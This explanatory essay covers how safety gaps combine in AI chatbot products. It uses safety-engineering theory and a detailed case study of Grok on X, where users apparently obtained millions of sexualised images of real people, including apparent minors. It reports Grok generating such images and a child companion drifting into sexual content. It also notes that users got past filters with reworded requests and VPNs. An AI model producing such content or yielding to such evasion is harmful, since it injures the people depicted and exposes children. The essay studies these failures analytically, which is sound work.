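# How moderate safety gaps combine across an AI product, and how to assess them

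## What it means for safety gaps to combine

A chatbot product has many parts, such as a language model, a sign-up page, filters, notifications and sharing buttons. A safety gap is a weakness in any one part that lets through harm or a step towards harm, and most products have several. The study of combined gaps is about what happens when they act on the same user at the same time. Most of its ideas come from safety engineering, which developed around reactors, chemical plants, ships and aircraft.

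Suppose four teams review a product and each finds one weakness. The age check lets some children in as adults, the content filter sometimes misses content it should block, users can post the chatbot's output publicly with little checking, and the product pushes people rather hard to come back. Each team judges the weakness it found tolerable, but that leaves open whether the product as a whole is tolerable.

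Nobody can tell from the four reports how serious the gaps are together. Each team assumed that the rest of the product was sound, and its verdict may or may not hold without that assumption. Some gaps overlap, affecting the same few users, and two of these do little more harm together than one alone. None of the four teams was responsible for checking whether these gaps overlap in this way, so someone still has to do it.

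### The product and its four areas

The product is everything the user meets: the model plus accounts, settings, filters, interface, notifications and sharing. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) make nearly the same distinction in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, where an "AI system" is a trained model with any filters around it, ready for someone to build into a product. They argue that tests of such a system are critical but insufficient, using misinformation as an example. A test can measure how often a model produces false statements, but whether anyone is deceived depends on who is reading, in what setting, and whether the application labels synthetic content. A list of prompts and answers contains none of that information. A model-level evaluation tests only the model's answers, while a product-level evaluation tests the working product through accounts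 like those of real users.

The gaps come from four areas of the product. *Identity* is the information the product has about its user. For example, a thirteen-year-old might enter a birth year that makes her nineteen. *Content policy* is what the product will and won't produce. A filter may block an explicit story but pass the same story when it opens as a school play. *Distribution* is who else sees the output. A boy might post a generated picture of a classmate, and his whole year group could have it by lunch. *Engagement design* is whatever brings people back and keeps them using the product, such as a streak counter that resets to zero if the user skips a day of chatting.

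Most of the illustrations use an invented chatbot, called the example product. It asks for a date of birth at sign-up but does not verify it. An age predictor also estimates age from how a person uses the service and can override the declared age. Users classified as under 18 get a teen mode with stricter content limits. The product also has companion characters, which keep streaks (counts of consecutive days of use) and send notifications when the user has been away. A button under each reply posts it to a public feed. Any numbers given for this chatbot show how a calculation works and are not estimates for a real service.

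### Four ways of combining

A gap in one part of a product can switch off a protection that depends on that part. Teen mode starts only if the product has classified the user as a teenager, so when the age predictor takes a fourteen-year-old for an adult, none of the stricter limits apply. The team that reviewed teen mode may have found no flaws, because it works correctly for the users placed in it. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in a handbook for engineers, describe the same structure in an aircraft. The maker of its lithium-ion batteries had estimated that a battery cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, yet two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had a system for clearing smoke, but the battery malfunction that produced the smoke also shut down the unit that powered the system.

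Even when no protection depends on another, harm can also get through if every barrier in a series fails. (A barrier is any measure meant to stop a harmful sequence of events or limit its consequences.) For a sexual story about a real person to reach the example product's feed, the model has to write it, and both the output filter and a check on the feed have to pass it. If these failures are independent, all three will rarely happen together. But if the filter and the feed check use the same classifier, a misspelling that gets past one will also get past the other. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it leaves the product with fewer independent barriers than the three it appears to have.

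The share button, by contrast, increases how many people each filter miss reaches, from one in a private chat to perhaps thousands on the feed, without making misses more frequent. Industrial accidents also vary in reach. *Accidents, Normal*, by the sociologist Charles Perrow, describes a US government finding after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. The government found that 17 releases in the United States over 20 years had had the same catastrophic potential. A catastrophe also needed the wrong wind, a dense population close by in flimsy houses, and no warning. Those conditions were missing in the US cases, so none became a disaster like Bhopal.

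Protections can also wear down with use. When streaks and notifications bring a user back every day for two months, that user makes more attempts at whatever the filter is meant to stop. Greater exposure alone lets more of those attempts through, even at a constant miss rate. A protection wears down when the miss rate itself rises, perhaps because the user has learned which phrasing works, or because many small concessions in a long conversation make another more likely. A reviewer who tries a thousand fresh prompts, one per conversation, measures only the initial miss rate and would not detect an increase by day sixty.

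Gaps can also accumulate without interacting. Suppose the example product leaks some users' email addresses and also has a voice feature loud enough to hurt people's ears. The total harm is the sum of the two, and fixing the leak would not make the voice feature any less harmful. A rough test for interaction is whether repairing one gap changes the harm that passes through the other. Repairing the age predictor means the adult filter's misses reach fewer children, so those two gaps interact. The size of an interaction is the amount by which the joint effect differs from what the separate effects predict. Anyone who reports an interaction has to state the scale, because adding the separate effects gives a different prediction from multiplying them.

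### What "tolerable" means

Accumulation alone can still make a product unacceptable, since enough tolerable harms may add up to an intolerable total. Whether they do depends on what "tolerable" means, and safety engineers use the word more strictly than most people would guess.

Sir Frank Layfield's 1986 report on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station recommended that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which distinguishes tolerable risks from acceptable ones, which people are content to leave alone. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit, trust that someone is controlling it properly, and expect to keep it under review and reduce it further when they can.

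HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the scheme beyond the nuclear industry and gave rough figures for the risk of death. A yearly risk of one in a million or less is broadly acceptable. The highest tolerable yearly risk is one in 1,000 for workers, and one in 10,000 for members of the public who bear a risk for the wider good. Between those levels, whoever runs the activity must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE offers these figures as guidelines rather than rigid benchmarks, and chatbots have no agreed equivalents.

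The reasoning carries over better than the numbers. A tolerable gap is one that an assessor would accept if it were the only one, given its likelihood and consequences, and that acceptance depends on the other controls. For example, a content team might tolerate an adult-content filter that misses some material because teen mode keeps children away from it. But teen mode relies on an age predictor, whose team tolerates its errors because they expect the filter to catch the worst content. Each team is relying on the other's control, and no one has checked whether either control is good enough to rely on.

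HSE also judges the total risk separately from the parts. It observed that an activity may pose a low average risk to each person while the sum across the population is more than society will tolerate, and that a low average can hide an unfair burden on the young. For accidents with many deaths, it proposed a separate limit: an event that kills 50 people or more is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. The limit applies to a whole site, such as all the manufacturing and storage units that one company controls in one place, so the company cannot have each tank assessed separately. The EU's AI Act has a similar double requirement for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, both the remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk must be acceptable.

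### Where the concern with interactions came from

Perrow's thinking began with Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where more than half of a reactor core melted in 1979. Perrow counted four failures, three of which had happened before and one of which was in a new safety device. Staff could have easily handled any one of them alone. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training.

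Perrow's book *Normal Accidents* (1984) turned this into a theory with two variables. In a system with high interactive complexity, parts affect each other in ways nobody planned. In a tightly coupled system, trouble spreads before anyone can step in. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone can fill in for an absent teacher. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow thought occasional accidents were inevitable in such systems, which is why he called them "normal". In the example product, the share button tightens the coupling because a post can spread before a person has looked at it.

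The psychologist James Reason gave the best-known picture of how safety gaps combine. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) compares a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, because an accident needs holes in many slices to line up for a moment. Some holes come from active failures, which are slips and violations by people in direct contact with the system. Others come from latent conditions, which are created by designers' and managers' decisions and can exist for years before contributing to an accident. Active failures are hard to foresee in detail, but an organisation can find and repair latent conditions before anything happens. This is encouraging for anyone assessing a chatbot, because a self-declared age or an unchecked feed is a latent condition in Reason's sense. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee,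 2020) traces the model's development over ten years, during which John Wreathall directly influenced it and Reason debated with Perrow, the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen and others.

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, cited court reports on Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Flixborough chemical plant and the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge. He read them as evidence that the organisations had drifted towards their accidents under pressure to cut costs, rather than suffering a coincidence of independent failures. Layered defences make this drift easy because breaching one of them has no visible effect. The breach saves money without revealing the danger, so it becomes routine. What one department can safely do also depends on which defences other departments have already given up, and it usually cannot see that.

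The capsizing of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* at Zeebrugge, which killed 193 people, shows how ordinary the gaps that combine into a disaster can be. Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* describes several of them. The ship was not on her usual route, and the loading ramp could not reach her upper vehicle deck at high spring tides, so the crew filled the forward ballast tanks to lower the bow. The crewman responsible for closing the bow doors had fallen asleep in his cabin. The first officer normally stayed to see them closed, but had gone up to the wheelhouse to keep the ship on schedule, which was common practice. The captain could not see the doors from there and had no indicator light. The car deck had no dividers, which made it easy for vehicles to drive on and off but let water run to one side when the ship turned. A few years earlier, a sister ship had sailed from Dover to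 Zeebrugge with her bow doors open and arrived without incident, which suggested that a ship could survive sailing that way.

On the *Herald*, people failed to do things they should have done. But *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, by the MIT engineer Leveson, argues that an accident can happen even when no component fails. One of its examples is the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft's software was meant to shut down the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected using sensors in the landing legs. Those sensors gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody had written it into the software's requirements. The software registered a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface, even though every part had met its specification.

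Leveson and Thomas describe when separate studies of a system's parts, like the four teams' reports, can validly be combined. The parts must operate independently, behave the same alone as they do together, and have no feedback loops, and their interactions must be simple enough to examine in pairs. The example product's parts are not independent, because teen mode waits for the age predictor. Its streaks also create a feedback loop, since a longer streak leads to more use, which extends the streak. Leveson's hazard analysis method, STPA, is designed to find unsafe interactions of this kind.

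Perrow concluded that some systems with catastrophic potential should be abandoned, scaled back or redesigned. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, call this too pessimistic, because the only engineering remedy he considers is redundancy. They agree that extra safeguards add complexity and can cause accidents themselves. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But designers can also remove connections between parts of a system. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers split the sky into sectors that barely affect one another. In the example product, designers could start every account in teen mode, so that a missing age estimate cannot switch the limits off, or remove the share button from companion chats.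 Either change would remove a path between two gaps without adding another filter.

Perrow held that true system accidents, in which failures interact, are rare, and that accidents from a failed component are vastly more common. He judged that Bhopal and Chernobyl, which Rasmussen cites as cases of drift, were not system accidents, because designers, managers and workers had made large and clearly avoidable mistakes. Anyone who explains a disaster as a combination of small weaknesses therefore has to show that the weaknesses were small. That applies to Grok on X, where weak age checks, loose content limits and public sharing occurred together.

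## Grok on X: weak age checks, loose content limits and public sharing together

xAI, an Elon Musk company that has since become part of SpaceX, makes a chatbot called Grok. It produces text, speech, images and video, and it offers companion characters for people to talk to. Grok has an app and a website of its own. It also has an account, @grok, on Musk's social network X, where users can tag it in a post and get an answer that everyone can read.

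*AI Risk Assessment* (2026), by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies young people and technology, rated Grok's overall risk "unacceptable". In the nonprofit's announcement (Common Sense Media, 2026), its head of AI assessments, Robbie Torney, said that most chatbots have some safety gaps, but "what sets Grok apart is how the failures intersect". If he is right, Grok is a real case of gaps combining, though it is much harder to show that the gaps were tolerable.

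### What the testers did and found

The testers ran a product-level evaluation from November 2025 to 22 January 2026. They used the iOS app, the website and the @grok account, with test accounts for ages 13 to 17, and in the app they tried both honest and false ages. They used the free plan and the paid one, SuperGrok, and tried chat, voice, images, video and companions with Kids Mode, Grok's setting for under-18s, on and off.

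Common Sense Media states several limitations. Its findings describe Grok as of 16 January, and the test accounts may have missed some harmful outputs. The testers avoided sophisticated jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model past its restrictions) that most teenagers could not use, and they relied partly on press reports for the scale of the image scandal. The findings are also examples and patterns, without failure rates, so readers can't tell how often a companion drifted into sexual content.

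The simplest gap was in age checks. The website did not ask users their age, and the app accepted any birth date they entered. Grok had no age prediction, and its answers did not change when testers mentioned teachers, homework or parents. It occasionally asked whether the user was 18 and continued if the user said yes.

Content limits were weak for both adults and declared teenagers. With Kids Mode on, testers still got sexualised images, language that played down sexual violence, and a cruel joke about fat people. A 14-year-old's test account got specific guidance on violence and illegal drugs through @grok. On mental health, Grok elaborated on testers' delusions, made diagnoses from ordinary complaints such as tiredness, and encouraged testers' reluctance to tell an adult how they felt. It presented conspiracy theories about vaccines and the moon landing as plausible, and it added ethnic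 and gender stereotypes to prompts that contained none. The only thing testers praised was how well Grok kept track of long conversations.

### How one gap led to another

Teenagers who gave their true age in the app got a restricted version of Grok, with default chat, two children's voice modes, image generation for subscribers, and a single companion, a red panda called Good Rudi. These restrictions, however good, didn't apply to teenagers who gave a false age or opened the website, who got the adult companions, a "sexy" mode and a "conspiracy" mode.

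A perfect age check would have moved teenagers from the adult product into Kids Mode, which still produced sexualised images. This would have helped, because the adult companions were more explicit, but it would have helped more if Kids Mode had worked. The link between weak age checks and harm is therefore weaker than it first appears.

In long conversations, Good Rudi began to answer in the voices of Grok's adult companions, with sexual content supposedly reserved for over-18s. Common Sense Media does not say how long this took. A tester who stopped early could easily have judged Good Rudi suitable for a 13-year-old.

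Other features encouraged the kind of use in which Good Rudi drifted. Streaks unlocked clothing for companions, time spent talking raised a "relationship level", and push notifications invited users back, sometimes into a sexual scenario. When a tester asked a companion to talk all night, it agreed at once. Together with the drift, these findings suggest that the protection weakened with use, but the testers observed the features and the drift separately. They did not measure whether streaks made anyone talk for longer, or report that streaks led an account into the drift.

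The testers also found that the public @grok account had looser rules on stereotypes, abuse and conspiracy theories than the app and website, so Grok's limits were weakest where the most people could see the results. Torney made the same point to Klein (2026), in *‘Grok’ Chatbot Is Bad for Kids, Review Finds*, adding that the chatbot's provocative style was "a feature, not a bug".

These links form two paths. One runs through missing age checks, companions and streaks, and ends with a teenager in a private conversation. The other runs through loose content limits and public posting, and ends with a picture that strangers can see. This second path, which made Grok notorious, hardly depends on the age check, because an adult can request the picture and the person in it need not use Grok.

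### How a public reply became an image factory

According to press reports that Common Sense Media cites, people had been getting @grok to undress women in photographs since June or July 2025. The Independent reported that on 29 December X gave users a feature for altering real photos, and the practice spread worldwide over the new year.

Users tagged @grok under strangers' photographs and asked, in a few words, for the person's clothes to be removed or replaced with a bikini. Grok made the picture and posted it from its account. Most image tools separate making a picture from publishing it, which gives the user time to reconsider and the company a chance to check the result. On X, a single request did both. Users could also start from a picture already on the network, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*. Each public reply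 probably drew in more users by showing everyone in the thread what to type.

The first widely quoted figure, nearly 6,700 an hour in early January, came from Bloomberg. Common Sense Media repeats it without explaining how it was calculated, and calls it a count of requests in one place and a count of images in another. The two counts could differ a lot, depending on how many requests Grok refused.

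The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok's image feature produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or roughly 11,400 an hour. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that the feature produced between 29 December and 8 January, and classified them with the help of AI. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, were sexualised. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which scales up to about 23,300.

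The larger estimate has almost no sampling error, because the sample of 20,000 is large, but its classification is a weakness. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the Center did not examine the original photos or the prompts, and did not determine whether anyone had consented. The 3 million may therefore include pictures of imaginary people and pictures users made of themselves. The children's figure rests on only 101 images, and sampling error alone puts it anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Some later writers present it as more certain than it is. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but that number is a central estimate, not a minimum, and the Center's category was sexualised images of likely children, which is not a legal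 finding about each image.

In its own, deliberately conservative review, The New York Times (2026) estimated that at least 41% of posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. That count excludes men and children and covers only nine days, so it is compatible with the Center's higher figure. Even by the lower count, Grok was posting about 200,000 such images a day on X.

### From a failure rate to a number of people

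All three estimates count images or requests. The number of people who saw them is a different quantity, and it depends on distribution. A filter test produces a failure rate, and two more numbers turn that rate into exposure:

views of harmful output = replies × failure rate × average views per harmful reply

Suppose the example product gives a million replies a month, and one in a thousand is harmful and gets past the filter. If all chats are private, only the person who asked sees each of these 1,000 replies, for a total of 1,000 views. If users post 5% of them to the public feed, where each gets 400 views, the 50 posts add 20,000 views. If the product posts every reply automatically, as @grok does, the 1,000 harmful replies get 400,000 views. A model-level evaluation would give the same score in all three cases, because the filter is equally good in each. To bring the automatic version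 down to 1,000 views, the filter would have to let through 1/400 as many harmful replies.

The average number of views has to be the average for harmful replies alone, because a feed that promotes whatever gets reactions may show a shocking picture to far more people than an ordinary post. A few posts can also account for most of the views, and by the time a moderator deletes one of them a day later, nearly everyone who would see it may already have done so.

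Averages are also misleading when the rules are loosest where the audience is largest. Suppose half of the million replies are private, with one in a thousand harmful, and half are public, with five in a thousand harmful and 400 views each. Using the average failure rate of three in a thousand and the average of about 200 views per reply, we would estimate 600,000 views of harmful replies. The true total is just over a million, because the public half has both the higher failure rate and nearly all the viewers. @grok had this combination, so a single average failure rate for all of Grok would have understated the exposure.

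Real figures for the last term of the formula are rare. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that millions of scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram generated billions of impressions in the EU. Taken literally, "millions" and "billions" suggest roughly a thousand views per advert. Platforms are paid to deliver adverts, so the ratio for replies on X could be quite different.

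View counts also don't show how many people were exposed. A total of 400,000 views could mean 400,000 people seeing one picture each, or 40,000 people seeing ten. Recommendation makes repeated exposure more likely. The European Commission raised this concern in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, a preliminary finding about the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's recommender. For image abuse, the formula also leaves out the person in the picture. A fake nude of a schoolgirl can do terrible damage with only thirty viewers if they are her classmates, so an assessor needs to count the people depicted as well as the viewers.

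### xAI's repairs and its explanation

xAI first reduced the number of people who could ask. On 9 January, it limited image generation through Grok on X to paying users. This did nothing to the failure rate. Popular AI reports Virginia's claim, in a later lawsuit, that people could still produce abusive images after the change, and observes that a paywall only decides who can request an edit. Common Sense Media was harsher, and accused xAI of making money from the surge.

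As a second measure, X announced on 14 January that Grok would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. The next day, Common Sense Media found that it was still relatively easy to get revealing deepfakes with a free account. Users had switched to less obvious wording, or used virtual private networks to hide their country, since the blocks applied only where such images were illegal.

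Removal was also slow. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 sampled images of children were still public on X, though all were at least a week old. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* adds that anyone with the direct link could still open a picture after its post was deleted.

It is unclear how much the two restrictions helped. The Center's count stops on 8 January, the day before the first restriction, so it can't be used to compare the periods before and after. The problem continued beyond January. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), published in October, cites Reuters' finding that Grok was still producing sexualised images of people even when users said outright that the subjects had not consented.

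In January, X and xAI blamed user requests and "adversarial hacking" of Grok. In November, X's safety team said that its rules prohibit sexual content involving minors and explicit images of real people without consent, that users had deliberately got around the safeguards, and that the company had since tightened them. Sherwood News' *California AG launches probe into xAI and Grok over sexualized deepfakes* reports that Musk wrote in January that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok. His denial covers only nudity, while the Center also counted other sexualised images, including children in bikinis.

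Hacking doesn't convincingly explain the whole episode, though some users certainly did work around the limits. The original requests were plain, such as asking for a bikini, and the testers who still got results in mid-January avoided sophisticated techniques. Few of the people who generated several million images in 11 days can have been skilled attackers.

### What regulators and courts had decided by December 2026

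In the EU, the UK and the US, the main cases were all still open in early December 2026.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify, analyse and reduce the risks their services create. X had filed three annual risk reports, and according to Vergnolle, none of them listed Grok as a potential risk. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" and described its controls as managed. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a system related to it. This is a severe case of the four-team problem, because X's assessors covered the network but left out Grok, which soon produced large numbers of abusive images there. The European Commission's investigation was still pending on 3 December, the week a new EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. The €120 million fine X received in late 2025 was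 for earlier breaches, and Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that the EU accepted X's remedies for them in July 2026.

Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened its investigation into X on 12 January 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* describes Ofcom's plan to test both services in February and March with its own accounts and devices, a product-level evaluation. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that, under specific conditions, pornography behind X's age gate stayed accessible to users who had not proved they were adults. X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it. Ofcom noted that the flaw was not directly related to the reports about Grok. On 14 October it narrowed the case to illegal content, and it has not yet made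 any findings. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

Distribution also affects regulation in Britain, where the same chatbot output can be regulated on X but not in a private app. Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* explains that when users share AI output on a social network, the Online Safety Act treats it like a post written by a person. A chatbot that interacts only with its own user falls outside the Act if it also cannot generate pornography and does not search multiple websites or databases.

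The American cases are more scattered. In January, attorneys general from more than 30 states and territories wrote to xAI with demands, California opened an investigation, and a class action began in federal court. Baltimore sued in March under its consumer protection ordinance (City of Baltimore, *Complaint*, 2026). Four people who say Grok made sexualised images of them were opposing xAI's attempt to move their proposed class action from San José to Texas, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November, alleging that the companies misled consumers about their safeguards. Oregon also argues that offering Grok with such weak safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice. No court had ruled on those allegations.

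### Whether the gaps were moderate

Common Sense Media scores a product on eight principles, then gives it one overall rating. It rated Grok "Unacceptable" on seven of the principles. Only Grok's use of data did better, at "High" risk. Grok therefore appears to be a poor example of moderate weaknesses, because it fails on almost every principle.

The seven ratings overlap, however. The missing age check counts against Grok under both child safety and effectiveness, and the looser rules of @grok come up under effectiveness, fairness and accountability. One severe gap could therefore lower several ratings. It is more informative to ask whether each gap was tolerable.

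Several of these gaps would be tolerable on their own. Self-declared age would be acceptable for a chatbot whose adult version was mild. Public replies are ordinary on a social network and would be fine for a chatbot with reliable content limits. Streaks are harmless in a language-learning app. But no assessor would accept an image editor that makes sexualised pictures of real people, some of them children, simply because a user asks, even in a private app with perfect age checks. A Kids Mode that fails with the age set to 14 is not much better. The image episode was therefore a single intolerable gap whose harm was greatly multiplied by public sharing on X. Perrow did not count Bhopal as a system accident, and he probably would not have counted this one either.

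The gaps are also unlikely to have arisen together by chance. The November lawsuits allege that Grok had a mode built to produce nudity (Associated Press, *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, 2026). Vergnolle argues that the companies removed guardrails or never built them because they wanted speed, edginess and market value, and cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. X disputes that its safeguards were the problem, and the courts have not yet weighed the evidence. If the critics are right, the weak protections had a common cause, and an assessor who treated them as independent would have badly underestimated the chance of finding them all together.

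The case gives some support to the idea that safety gaps multiply one another. People were already getting Grok to undress women in photos in the summer of 2025, so the content gap had existed for months when X made it easy to edit photos on the network at the end of December. Within days, the images numbered in the millions. The increase seems to have come from combining the existing content gap with a much easier way to make and share images. This evidence is only suggestive, because there is no comparable count for the summer and the new feature may also have changed what Grok would produce.

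### Which single repair would have prevented most of the harm

The right fix for the images is a firm limit on content. Halving any one term in the formula for views halves the result, so a better filter and a smaller audience can reduce views equally, but they differ in how well they protect the people depicted. If Grok had reliably refused to sexualise photos of real people, the pictures would not have existed, in public or in private. Ending the public replies would have cut the audience, but users could still have made the pictures in the app and posted them by hand. Age checks would have done little, because adults could make the images and the children depicted were not the ones requesting them.

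The attorneys general suggested something in between. They demanded, among other things, that X users be able to control whether Grok can edit their content, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office. This would have protected photos posted by people who knew about the setting, but not photos that someone else had saved and uploaded. The January restrictions also show that a content limit is easier to announce than to enforce. Until a reliable limit existed, the safest choice would have been to disable editing for photos of people, though this would have blocked many harmless edits.

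For teenagers who used Grok themselves, however, no single repair would have provided most of the protection they needed. A better age check would put more of them into a Kids Mode that fails, and a better Kids Mode would do nothing for those whom Grok treats as adults. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the example product's age check recognises 30 of every 100 teenagers, and its teen mode protects 20% of those it covers, so that 6 are safe. Raising recognition to 90 of every 100 would protect 18, raising teen mode's success rate to 90% would protect 27, and doing both would protect 81.

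## How errors about a user's age disable other protections

Teen mode, in that calculation, is a *conditional protection*, which means it operates only if the product has first classified the user in a particular way. Designers often attach several protections to the same classification, so a single error can disable them all. A chatbot that mistakes a fourteen-year-old for an adult may drop the stricter content limits, the break reminders, the alerts to her parents and the ban on advertising.

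According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (18 August 2026), ChatGPT now gives users the teen experience if they state an age between 13 and 17 or if OpenAI's system estimates that they are under 18. This experience consists of extra settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that ChatGPT activates for accounts known or suspected to belong to teenagers, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). It is not a separate app or model.

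OpenAI's parental alerts also require a parent and a teenager to have linked their accounts. The teenager chooses whether to link them and can unlink them at any time. Even a linked family can lose protection if ChatGPT wrongly concludes that the teenager has turned 18. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* advises parents in this position to talk to their child, since only the account holder can complete the age check. The family may then have to reconnect the accounts.

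### Four kinds of age assurance

Age assurance is any method of establishing a user's age. Every method can mistake a minor for an adult, which removes protections the minor needs, or mistake an adult for a minor, which restricts the adult unnecessarily. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests software that estimates age from faces. *innovatrics_003* (2026), NIST's results page for one such program, defines a false positive as a minor who passes as an adult and a false negative as an adult who fails to pass.

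With self-declaration, the user types a birth date and the product accepts it. Adults have little reason to pretend to be younger, so nearly all the errors are minors who pass as adults, and the error rate is the share of minors who lie. Grok's app relied on this method alone.

Predicting age from behaviour can correct a false birth date without asking the user for anything. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists some of the inputs: the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how they use the account and how long it has existed. The system predicts whether the user is under 18, and the prediction can change as evidence accumulates. The method is therefore weakest on new accounts, which provide little evidence.

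The only public error rate for OpenAI's age predictor comes from a leak. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the predictor at one point misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. About 100 million teenagers use ChatGPT each week, so a similar error rate could affect millions of them. OpenAI told the Journal that its predictor performs to industry standards and that no such system will ever be foolproof. The predictor also misclassifies some adults as minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults placed in teen mode during the global rollout but doesn't give a number.

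Face estimation has much better public data. The software estimates an age in years from a photograph, and whoever uses it chooses a cut-off. If the cut-off is 18, a 17-year-old who looks 18 will pass. Shops that sell alcohol have the same problem, and many ask anyone who looks under 25 for proof of age. NIST's "Challenge 25" test copies this practice. Biometric Update's *Regula tops NIST facial age estimation benchmark in first appearance* explains that the test measures how reliably software flags people of about 17 for a further check.

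The best programs now rarely mistake minors for adults. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that in May 2026 one company's program had the lowest false positive rate on Challenge 25, at 1.7%, give or take one percentage point. In NIST's first results, from May 2024, false positive rates on one set of photographs ranged from 4.7% to 35.3%, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST ACCS*. Programs still wrongly fail adults more often than they wrongly pass minors. In the May 2026 update, another company's program had false negative rates of 6.0% for females, the lowest NIST had recorded, and 12.8% for males, the second-lowest.

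The 1.7% is not comparable with the 12% for ChatGPT's predictor, because a teenager has to look 25 to get past Challenge 25. Keeping teenagers out is much harder when the cut-off is 18. In October 2024, the best program's estimates for 13- to 16-year-olds were off by 1.88 years on average, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*. An error of that size will rarely get a 13-year-old classified as an adult, but it often will for a 17-year-old. NIST also tests on visa photos, mugshots and pictures from immigration offices and border crossings, so its error rates don't cover a boy who has his older brother pose for the selfie.

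A document check reads a birth date from a passport or other official record, and may compare the record's photograph with a selfie. It is the most precise of the four methods when the document is genuine and belongs to the user. There seems to be no published error rate comparable to NIST's. Biometric Update's *Age assurance tech trial highlights providers for verification estimation* quotes an Australian trial's finding that accuracy depends on both the technology and "the authenticity, accuracy and timeliness of the data". The trial also noted gaps affecting many First Nations communities, where adults without reliable records may fail the check.

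ChatGPT combines all four methods. It starts from the declared age and then applies prediction. An adult wrongly placed in the teen experience can get out by showing a live selfie, a government ID or both to Persona, an outside company. But OpenAI does not offer the "Verify age" option in the settings of accounts it already classes as adult, and a teenager with such an account would have no reason to use it. The stronger checks therefore mostly correct errors that restrict adults, while the predictor is left to catch minors classed as adults. OpenAI also stops running age prediction on an account once Persona has confirmed that the user is an adult, so if the confirmation was wrong, the user's later behaviour will not restore the teen protections.

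### How the Institute tested ChatGPT for Teens

Child-safety experts disagreed about how promising the launch was, but all those interviewed for Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* wanted extensive independent testing before anyone recommended the product to families. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, published such a test on 7 October and rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) discloses that the institute takes money from philanthropy and industry, including the makers of some products it evaluates, but says the institute keeps complete editorial independence.

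The Institute ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half between 13 July and 17 August and the rest between 25 August and 28 September. After the launch, it confirmed that its accounts had received the teen features, then repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts. Most accounts had stated ages from 13 to 17, some with a linked parent and some without. The design isolates the effect of the launch fairly well, but OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between July and September, and the test cannot separate the two effects. The testers left out voice, image generation and group chats, worked only from the San Francisco Bay Area, and did not calculate agreement between their scorers.

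Its results contain two kinds of failure that would look the same to a parent: teen protections that never switch on, and teen protections that are on but do not work.

### Teen protections that never switched on

To test whether ChatGPT would notice a teenager who had lied about her age, the Institute registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and used them as young adolescents would. Over seven days, the testers sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 new chats, during and after school hours. They asked about puberty, locker combinations, summer camps and middle-school homework, and mentioned needing a parent's permission or a lift. Eventually they said outright that they were 13.

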